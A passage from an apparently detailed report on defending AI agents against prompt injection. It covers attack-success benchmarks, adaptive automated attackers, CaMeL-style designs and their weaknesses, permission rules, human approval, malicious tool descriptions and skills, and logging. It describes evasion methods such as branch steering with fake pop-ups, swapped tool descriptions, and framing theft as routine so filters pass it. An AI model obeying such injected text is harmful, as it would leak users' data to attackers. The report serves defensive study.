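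Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in five and their mistakes were unrelated, one attack in 25 would pass both. But text that describes theft as routine record-keeping could lead to a tool call that also looks like routine record-keeping. If the layers tended to miss the same attacks for this reason, the share that passed both would be closer to one in five.

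Anthropic's best results for auto mode come from a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and these fell in ten of the scenarios. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded. Red teamers had created the attacks by testing them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this was a static test, with attacks that weren't adapted to auto mode. The result is encouraging, but given how Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign fared when attackers adapted, it is weak evidence that auto mode would stop someone who studies it and tries to get around it.

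### What the Gray Swan competition found

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, human attackers succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts (about 3.2%). Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

Few attempts succeeded, but for every model the number of successes grew roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. The lines did not flatten, as they would have if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. They did not clearly steepen either, so participants were not getting noticeably better at breaking a model as the contest went on. Participants could move freely between models and scenarios, which may hide both effects. Still, the pattern suggests that another 100,000 attempts would have produced a few thousand more successes.

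Capability and robustness to attack correlated only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model at the time, had the highest attack success rate. A company therefore can't rely on capability tests to choose a secure model.

One of the competition's 13 models was Meta's SecAlign-70B, which belongs to the same line of work as MetaSecAlign. None of the 13 had an attack success rate above 8.5%, which seems hard to reconcile with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported. The most likely reason is that the competition measured the share of attempts that succeeded, whereas an automated search usually counts a scenario as broken once it finds one text that works.

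### Claude Fable 5.1 against known attacks and a trained attacker

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The current version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most had rates between 24% and 53%.

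Anthropic also ran Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios. It succeeded in 31 scenarios without the probes and 18 with them. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it for longer on a wider range of attacks.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
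| Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| The same, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios |
| The same, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios |
| The same, with probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios |

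The benchmark and the coding tests assume different attackers. The benchmark's attacker has collected attacks that worked elsewhere and tries up to 15 of them unchanged. Gray Swan shares each lab's competition data with that lab, so a vendor can train its next model on similar attacks. The coding tests' attacker knows which task the agent will do, has practised on it, and can try 200 times without anyone stepping in. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt.

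In one respect, though, the coding tests were less demanding than a real attack could be. Gray Swan trained the first attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it on Fable 5.1 without retraining, whereas a real attacker with access to Fable 5.1 could practise on it first.

The results also differ because safeguards interacted unexpectedly. Fable 5.1 has a classifier to stop people from using it for hacking, and when the classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

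So the 31 broken scenarios are better evidence about Opus 4.8 than about Fable 5.1. They are still the right figures for a customer, who gets the whole product and not the model alone. But they don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks by itself, because it answered only the requests that the hacking classifier let through, which may have been the milder ones. In other tests, Fable 5.1 itself occasionally failed, including four times on Gray Swan's benchmark and once in the computer-use test.

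The older fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered many requests in all three tests, so its results also allow a comparison of the attackers. It looked almost immune on the benchmark, where only one of 1,653 attempts on it succeeded (0.06%). The first Shade attacker succeeded in 9.77% of its attempts on the model. The published figures imply a rate of about 90% for the stronger attacker, since Opus 4.8 answered roughly 64% of the requests and accounted for all the successes. The scenarios were not identical, but the gap is so wide that most of it probably comes from the attacker's training.

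The probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by a little over three quarters against both Shade attackers. But they protected 13 scenarios in which the first attacker would otherwise have succeeded, and only two in which the stronger one would have. They removed about 80% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5 but only about 19% against Claude Sonnet 5, so a developer can't assume that a detector will work as well on one model as it did on another.

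### Scores that change while the model stays the same

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 put the success rate of attacks on the model at 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The September card lists the rate as 4.8%, and Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%.

The main change was in the benchmark. Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models that recent competitions had targeted, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It also began running these tests with its classifiers on, so an older model may have answered some of the requests. On the same version of the benchmark, the rate fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Comparing the September figure for Fable 5.1 with the July figure for Opus 5, which was 2.0%, understates the progress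 because the benchmark changed in between.

Other comparisons make a model look safer than it is. The July card also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, the result behind The Decoder's headline. By September the stronger Shade attacker was succeeding against Opus 5 at least once in each of 40 coding scenarios, and in 90.93% of attempts overall. The results don't contradict each other, because browsing and coding are different settings, but the browser result was a poor guide to how the model would do in coding against a better attacker.

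Later releases seem to continue the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than the other models evaluated. Resisting instructions hidden in third-party text and refusing a user's malicious request are separate traits, so a vendor can improve one while the other gets worse. In October, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported gains for Claude Haiku 5.5. These gains matter for high-volume applications such as email sorting, where a company may want a cheap model.

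None of these figures covers the newest flagship models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. There is some evidence that attacks can still work on Google's Gemini 4 generation, because *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark that does, though it has an interest in advertising a hard test. If it is right, the other benchmarks have become too easy for customers to learn much from them about that model.

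### Whether falling rates make the risk manageable

The optimistic case is that companies already accept imperfect security elsewhere. Spam filters let some spam through and banks lose some money to fraud, but both are still worth having. An attack that once worked on most models now fails more than 99% of the time against the best ones if attackers copy it unchanged. Doing better takes skill, time and a realistic copy of the target to practise on. Many attackers will choose an easier victim, particularly while other widely used models are at least ten times as vulnerable on the same benchmark. Layers of screening make attacks harder still, and each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice.

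This argument works best for opportunistic attacks on low-value targets and is weaker where a single success is valuable. One spam message is a nuisance, but one injected email could expose a company's merger documents. An attacker seeking those documents has good reason to keep trying, and the coding results suggest that persistence works. With the probes on, the stronger Shade attacker failed in 87% of its attempts but still broke nine scenarios in ten. A few dozen failures are a small burden for software that writes its own attacks. They become a real obstacle only if somebody is watching for failed attempts and responds to them.

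The falling attack success rates are also weaker evidence of better defences than they seem, because rates also fall as a test gets old. They jumped again each time someone used a stronger attacker, first against the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined and then against Opus 5, within months of its release. The Decoder noted that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Stronger evidence of progress would be a model that withstood attackers who had trained on that same model with all its safeguards running. Fable 5.1's results on the requests it answered directly hint that this may be possible, but no one has yet published such a test of it.

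The company with the email assistant should rate different attackers separately. Its closest match on Gray Swan's benchmark is the tool-use scenarios, where the success rate against Fable 5.1 rounded to 0.0% even after 15 attempts. If the assistant uses that model, the company could reasonably lower the "High?" rating for an injection from a stranger who reuses old attacks. Anthropic's card contains no Shade test of tool use, so the company has no comparable figure for a rival who buys the same assistant and rehearses on it for a week. The company should keep the "High?" rating for that attacker, and it would have to rely on controls outside the model to limit what a successful injection can do.

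## Designs that limit what a successful attack can do

A company that expects some prompt injections to succeed can limit the damage with deterministic controls, such as code that stops an AI assistant from emailing a contract to a stranger. These rules are hard to write because they must block attackers without also blocking employees doing their jobs.

### How CaMeL works

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models, one that plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, and another that reads untrusted content but has no tools. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after more than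 two years of "alarmingly little progress".

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL handles a request. For example, an employee might ask the email assistant to tell a supplier when a delivery is due.

1. The planner, a model that sees the employee's request but not the inbox, writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
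message  = latest_email(sender="orders@supplier.example")
order    = reader("Which order is this about?", message)
schedule = search_files("delivery schedule")
date     = reader("When is this order due?", order, schedule)
send_email(to="orders@supplier.example", body=date)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the planner never sees.

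3. When the program has to extract something from a text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, a second model without tools. An injection can make the reader return a wrong value, but the reader can't call a tool or send instructions to the planner.

4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so the date carries the tags of both the supplier's message and the schedule.

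5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy could block any email whose text comes from a file that the recipient may not read.

If the schedule is internal, this policy stops the last line, and the assistant has to ask the employee to approve the reply.

In this design, the email assistant handles outsiders' text much as a parameterised query handles user input. The planner fixes the structure of the program before any of that text arrives, and the interpreter treats the text as a value to fill in.

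### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The application can make only the tool calls in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it can't add a new branch. For example, the program above has no line that deletes messages, so an email can't make it delete any.

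Control-flow integrity doesn't cover the contents of a tool call. An injection could make the reader return a confidential price from the schedule instead of the date, and the planned reply would carry it to the supplier. CaMeL relies on the developer's policies to prevent this, so its guarantee about data is only as good as those policies.

Even good policies leave some attacks possible. An injection can still make the assistant give the employee a false summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the CaMeL paper explicitly leaves this harm out of scope. CaMeL also trusts everything in the user's request, including any text the user has pasted from an attacker's web page.

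An attacker can also try to choose among the planned branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this attack branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner wrote branches for routine obstacles such as cookie pop-ups, so a fake pop-up inside an advertisement could trigger one of these branches and lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies are little help here because the same click command could close a window or open a malicious page.

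CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a program that marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the removal, and the interpreter never tags the mark as secret even though it reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL retries blocked programs in a loop that it doesn't track. Whether the policy blocks a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough runs could reveal the whole secret. These leaks are probably harder to exploit than an ordinary injection because they depend on how the trusted planner writes its program.

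In response, Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and gave computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gaps. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proofs cover the tracking, but the developer still has to decide which payments to forbid.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. Although every agent followed its own plan, the messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added an email to an outside address.

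The proposed remedy is a separate channel for data, so that a planner reads only the instructions it receives from another agent. The test used a version of AgentDojo that divides the work between agents, with 949 attack scenarios for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel.

### The cost in completed tasks

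On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Later tests found larger drops in task completion. Of these, CaMeL did worst on the benchmark in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks that the agent can't fully plan in advance.

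| Test | Type of task | Effect of CaMeL on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office, travel, Slack and banking | 77% with CaMeL, 84% without |
| AgentDojo, banking only | Payments and account changes | Turning on the policies halves CaMeL's score |
| AssetOpsBench | Industrial maintenance by several agents | Average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | Leading models keep at most 57% of their performance |
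| AgentDyn | Open-ended tasks that need replanning | 0% with CaMeL on all four models, 10% to 60% without |

CaMeL ran without any policies in the AssetOpsBench and OSWorld tests, so it would probably complete fewer tasks with its full protection. The loss on the banking tasks gives a rough idea of how many fewer. A typical banking task is to pay a bill using an amount and recipient from a file, and a strict policy blocks that kind of payment.

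Better models avoid some of the performance loss. On AssetOpsBench, the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points. A better planner can anticipate more situations and write a more reliable program.

A system that commits to a plan before seeing the data can't plan for something it has no way of knowing, and Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most failures to this early commitment. By Li and colleagues' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, while all of AgentDyn's do. AgentDyn's tasks also include legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in first. CaMeL's score of zero may partly reflect how much work it takes to set up. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks.

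Designs that can revise their restrictions during a task leave the agent more useful. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates as the task proceeds. DRIFT starts from a plan but lets a second component approve departures from it. On the three commercial models tested in AgentDyn, agents using Progent completed 7% to 25% of tasks and those using DRIFT completed 30% to 37%, compared with 52% to 60% for undefended agents.

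Li and colleagues consider training the model more practical, because Meta's SecAlign model completed 55% of the tasks and attacks on it succeeded about 9% of the time. But they tested it with one generic attack from AgentDojo, and the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues broke a model trained in the same way. CaMeL's plan would stay fixed even if the attacker adapted.

CaMeL can also waste work, because it checks its policies only when it reaches each tool call and may block a plan partway through. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software translates the plan into a map of possible steps, searches the map for paths that break a rule, and sends any it finds back to the planner so that it can repair the plan. In their example, a rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, and the planner can add the missing approval step before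 any tool runs. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several ways to separate untrusted content from an agent's actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns, all meant to ensure that untrusted input cannot trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

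| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that requires reading the results or an action not on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted content | Changing course; an injection can still alter what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up by document or that need free text |
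| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text only as sealed variables, which a second model fills in | A planner that can react to the text; the second model's output can still be false |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Any step that the planner did not foresee |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Answers that depend on how the user phrased the request |

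Map-reduce limits an attack by restricting what the model reading each file can output. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The most an attacker can do is get a malicious file classified as an invoice, which they could have done anyway by writing a fake one.

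Context-minimisation addresses direct injection. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to win a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query and then removes the customer's wording from its context, so the added text can't influence the reply.

### Limits on a whole session

Meta's Rule of Two is simpler because it applies to the agent's tools and data and doesn't require a new architecture. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

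- A: it processes untrusted inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. Without supervision, the developer has to remove or restrict one. An email agent could read only messages from trusted senders (dropping A), work in a test environment without real data (dropping B), or send messages only to trusted recipients (restricting C). Meta also allows an agent's configuration to change during a session. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it opens the company's systems.

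Meta says the rule is meant to avoid the most severe outcomes and doesn't prevent lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answers. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) covers a talk in which Ariel Fogel called the rule a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence. It is also hard to decide what counts as "trusted", because a message from a trusted colleague may quote a stranger.

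A stricter rule lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. It resembles a principle that K. J. Biba set out in 1977, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data, and from then on it can't authorise anything that requires a higher level. In terms of permissions, a model that has read texts by n authors is left with

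P(model) = P(user) ∩ P(author₁) ∩ … ∩ P(authorₙ),

where P stands for a set of permitted actions and ∩ keeps only the actions that every set contains. Once the email assistant has read a stranger's message, it could do only what both the employee and the stranger may do. It could still show the employee an answer, but it could no longer search the company's files.

This rule would stop the assistant from acting as a confused deputy, but it would also prevent much of the assistant's work. To answer a supplier from the company's files, the assistant must read the supplier's message and then use access that the supplier lacks. CaMeL avoids this loss of access by never showing the message to the planner. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a finer rule that lets untrusted text supply some parts of an action but not others. For instance, text from a log file may be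 used to identify which program file failed, but should not determine which command to run on the live database.

All of these rules depend on knowing who wrote each piece of text. Narisetty and colleagues found that no system they surveyed adequately specified how to determine this. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, treats text as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### Sandboxes, allow-lists and credentials

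Developers can also restrict an agent without redesigning it. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. An allow-list names the commands it may run, the websites it may visit or the recipients it may contact. A scoped credential is a login that works only for certain data or actions.

Willison concluded in August 2026 that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. He was commenting on an incident in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked the command that would have stopped it. He recommended restricting the agent's network access and keeping home directories, keys and cloud credentials out of its reach.

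Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest restricting an agent's actions according to whether they can be undone. An agent may edit project files freely because the developer can inspect and reverse the changes, but uploading data needs tighter control because a disclosure can't be reversed.

These controls are deterministic, but each of them has known weaknesses:

- Sandboxes fail when the agent can influence their boundaries. In some attacks that Fogel described, the agent's own output redefined its sandbox. Nor does a sandbox restrict tools that run outside it, such as the messaging tool in the OpenClaw case study.
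- Allow-lists fail when an attacker can use the permitted items. Fogel said that some lists had made attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed already had approval.
- Credentials show that an agent may enter a system, but they don't settle which actions its user wanted, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* recommends keeping credentials away from the agent entirely. A separate program could hold the password and log in for the agent, which would stop an attacker from stealing the password but not from misusing the access.

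Permissions can also be too broad because they outlast the task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes issuing short-lived permissions for each task. A language model drafts them, and ordinary code checks that they never exceed what the user may do. For the delivery question, they might cover one file search and one reply. If the model drafts permissions that are too broad, an attacker could still use any of the employee's access they include.

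### Human approval

Most of these designs rely on human approval for actions that are both risky and necessary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think approval suits an email assistant fairly well, since an employee who has asked for a reply will probably be willing to read it. They advise against exempting messages to colleagues from approval, because an attacker could use one to ask a co-worker to ignore a security alert.

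Approval fails if the person can't see the problem. A reply may hide stolen data in characters that the screen doesn't display. Someone using a voice interface can't easily check a long draft, and someone without technical training may not understand a command that an agent is about to run.

Human reviewers also get tired. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning, and Narisetty and colleagues expect frequent requests to cause approval fatigue. None of them measures how often this happens. The concern is still plausible, because an employee who reviews 40 drafts each working day reads about 10,000 a year and may see thousands of harmless drafts before one that contains an attack.

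Even a system with a mathematical proof of security can depend on a person's decision to approve content. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, keeps untrusted content away from the protected model until somebody confirms its release, then treats it as trusted. Developers can reduce the burden on that person by asking less often and explaining each request. With CaMeL's tags, for example, the assistant could request approval only when a policy blocks a message, and show the employee which file the text came from.

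### The email assistant under the code-then-execute pattern

The company could rebuild its email assistant along the lines of CaMeL, with the planner, reader and interpreter described above. It would then need at least three policies:

1. The assistant may write only to addresses that the employee named or that are in the company's address book. An address taken from a message needs approval.
2. Text from a company file or another person's email may go only to someone who already has permission to read it. Anything else needs approval.
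3. Answers on the employee's screen may not load outside images.

Unlike the recipient limits in the earlier threat model, these policies also help against a dishonest supplier. The second policy checks the content, so a contract that the supplier isn't allowed to read would stop at the approval step. The supplier could still cause a wrong delivery date, or hide data in a draft that the employee approves.

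The assistant could still summarise messages, find documents and answer specific questions. It could no longer serve requests like these:

- "Deal with everything in my inbox." The planner can't know which actions the messages will require.
- "Do what Maria asks in her last email." The steps would have to come from the email, even though Maria is a colleague.
- "Find out why the delivery is late and sort it out." Each step depends on what the previous one reveals.
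- "Follow the supplier's instructions for registering us as a customer." The assistant can't adopt instructions from an outsider's message.

Some other requests would work only with the employee's help. If the employee asked the assistant to send an auditor the documents listed in her email, the assistant could extract the titles and find the files, but the employee would have to approve each file that the auditor doesn't already have permission to read.

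Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this kind of redesign to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. CaMeL completed no tasks on a benchmark by Li and colleagues in which the necessary actions always depend on what the agent finds. Both groups can be right, since neither measured what employees ask real assistants to do. A company could find out how much a redesign would limit its own assistant by logging a few weeks of requests and counting how many a fixed plan could handle.

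### Use and testing in 2026

There seems to be no survey of how many developers use these designs, but the available evidence suggests the stricter ones are uncommon. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes filters on inputs and outputs as the most common protection against prompt injection. It recommends having unprivileged agents turn untrusted text into restricted data types before a privileged agent acts on it. But developers have to build this separation into each application, which makes it hard to offer in a general platform. Popular personal agents such as OpenClaw are far from such designs, because they run with all the privileges of the person who starts them, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026).

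Adding controls to an existing agent is easier than rebuilding it. Progent can sit between an agent and its tools without changes to the agent, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this kind of addition feasible, at least in prototype. They are more worried about testing. Researchers have evaluated most of these systems with static attacks. Such attacks had already made many defences based on training or filtering look stronger than they were.

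Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and part of AgentDojo. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, which presented harmful actions as routine so that the model writing Progent's rules would permit them, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

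The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one handwritten type of attack on a weak model, and they suspect that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. They have not yet tried an attack that uses only actions the rules allow. Such an attack could simply get the redesigned email assistant to tell an important customer the wrong delivery date.

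## Third-party components, monitoring and repair after release

The redesigned email assistant would still depend on parts its developer did not write. The company would probably rent the planner and the reader from a model vendor and connect them to the mailbox with third-party software. An attacker who controls one of these parts may be able to attack the assistant without sending an email. Other flaws appear only when people use the assistant, so the company also needs a way to notice attacks and repair what its testing missed.

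### What an AI application takes from others

Attackers have long planted malicious packages in the public code libraries that conventional software relies on. AI applications use these libraries too, along with several other kinds of component.

| Component | What it supplies | How it can carry an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and tool requests | A hidden trigger changes its behaviour; some file formats can also run code when a program loads the model |
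| Training data | Examples for building or adapting a model | Anyone who can add to the data can try to plant a trigger or skew the answers |
| Retrieved documents | Facts for a particular request | Injected instructions or false facts |
| Tool server | Tools for the agent, often run by another company | Malicious code, or injections in the tools' descriptions and results |
| Skill | Downloadable instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts | The instructions misdirect the agent, or the scripts run with its access |

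Unlike conventional components, these components can do harm through their text as well as their code. In comments sent to NIST in March 2026, Anthropic described a compromised tool as both a code execution risk and a prompt injection risk, because its output goes straight into the model's context. A scanner that looks only for malicious code could therefore approve a tool whose only harmful part is its text.

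A model uses a tool's description to decide when and how to call the tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool server could hide instructions in that description. In one demonstration, the server supplied a harmless description while the user was approving the tool and replaced it later. The new description, which the user had not approved, made the agent misuse a trusted messaging tool and leak the user's messages.

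### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace

Criminals began using skills to spread malware soon after OpenClaw became popular. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 malicious skills that researchers found between 27 January and 1 February 2026 on GitHub and on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. The skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading or managing social media, and their convincing documentation tricked users, rather than the model, into installing malware.

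Estimates of the scale vary. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). A few days later, researchers had linked 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 (VPNCentral, *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*). Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks, though that share depends on which skills it chose. By any of these counts, the marketplace had a serious problem within weeks of opening. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

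Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that OpenClaw does not isolate skills from the agent's permissions, so a malicious skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts without exploiting a conventional software flaw.

Scanning has since made the attack harder but has not ended it. Unit 42 later found five more malicious skills that had got past ClawHub's scanners, partly by inflating their file sizes, according to TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*. The skills are no longer on the marketplace and their publishers' accounts are banned, but a takedown does not remove copies people have already installed.

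### Signatures, pinned versions and inventories

Developers have three common ways to keep track of components, all of which come from conventional software.

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. It would reveal whether an attacker had altered a trusted publisher's skill on its way to the user. It would not have stopped the ClawHub campaign if the criminals had signed their own skills, because the signatures would have been valid.

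Pinning restricts an application to one exact version of a component. The developer usually records a hash, a short value calculated from the component's contents, and the application refuses anything with a different hash. If the hash covered the tool descriptions, this would catch the switch that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Pinning works less well for a tool on another company's server, because the operator can change the code or the results without changing the description. Anthropic notes that an agent cannot detect such a change, whereas a user can inspect a pinned tool on their own machine. Pinning also delays security fixes, because somebody has to approve each new version.

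A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists what an application contains, and some formats can include models and datasets. If researchers report a flaw in a mail connector, a company with a good inventory can quickly find every application that uses the connector. But the inventory doesn't show whether a component is malicious, and it doesn't list the documents that an assistant retrieves while running.

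These checks establish what a component is, but somebody still has to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic calls curation by trusted parties the main defence today. It maintains a directory of reviewed connectors and advises people to try anything else in a sandbox before giving it real data. Reviewing components is hard for some of the same reasons as filtering injections, because an instruction to read a user's contacts could be legitimate in one skill and theft in another.

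### What to log and which signals to watch

An attack that gets past these checks may still leave traces. In the article comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. A record of tool calls alone would show only that the email assistant searched for a file and sent a message, both of which are routine. To investigate a leak, the company would also need to know what the employee had asked for and which outside messages were in the prompt at the time. The logs can't prove which sentence caused the action, but they can reduce the number of possible sources.

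The surrounding code should write these records because, as Anthropic points out, every action passes through it. Full logs contain private email, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the mailbox.

David C also expects attackers to need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. An injected email might make the assistant request a tool it doesn't have, or write to an address that a policy blocks. A single failure may just be a mistake by the model, but three failures on messages from the same sender, each closer to a working request, look more like someone refining an attack.

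Looking for patterns also keeps the number of alerts manageable. Suppose the company's assistants handle 10,000 messages a day and 1% of the harmless ones lead to a failed tool call. An alert for every failure would mean about 100 false alarms a day. If failures were independent, the chance of three in a row on harmless messages from one sender would be

0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Real failures are less independent than that, since a supplier's odd file format might cause the same error every time, but the pattern is still much rarer than a single failure.

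Some attacks would not set off this alarm. An attacker who has practised on their own copy of the product may succeed at the first attempt, using only permitted tool calls. Other attacks work slowly, by planting false information in an agent's memory. Anthropic warns that by the time the agent acts on it, scanners will already have cleared the original document, and the action will look like normal reasoning. The company could also watch for successful actions that are unusual, such as a file search that has nothing to do with the employee's request.

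There is little agreement on how to do any of this. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that several organisations, in comments to NIST in March 2026, called standards for logging what agents do underdeveloped. The software company Elastic proposed monitoring centres that learn an agent's normal behaviour, isolate the agent when it deviates and reverse its actions. Reversing actions would help with an altered file, but not with an email that has already reached a stranger. Plans for responding to alerts are lagging too, according to Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, in an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May.

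### EchoLeak from report to repair

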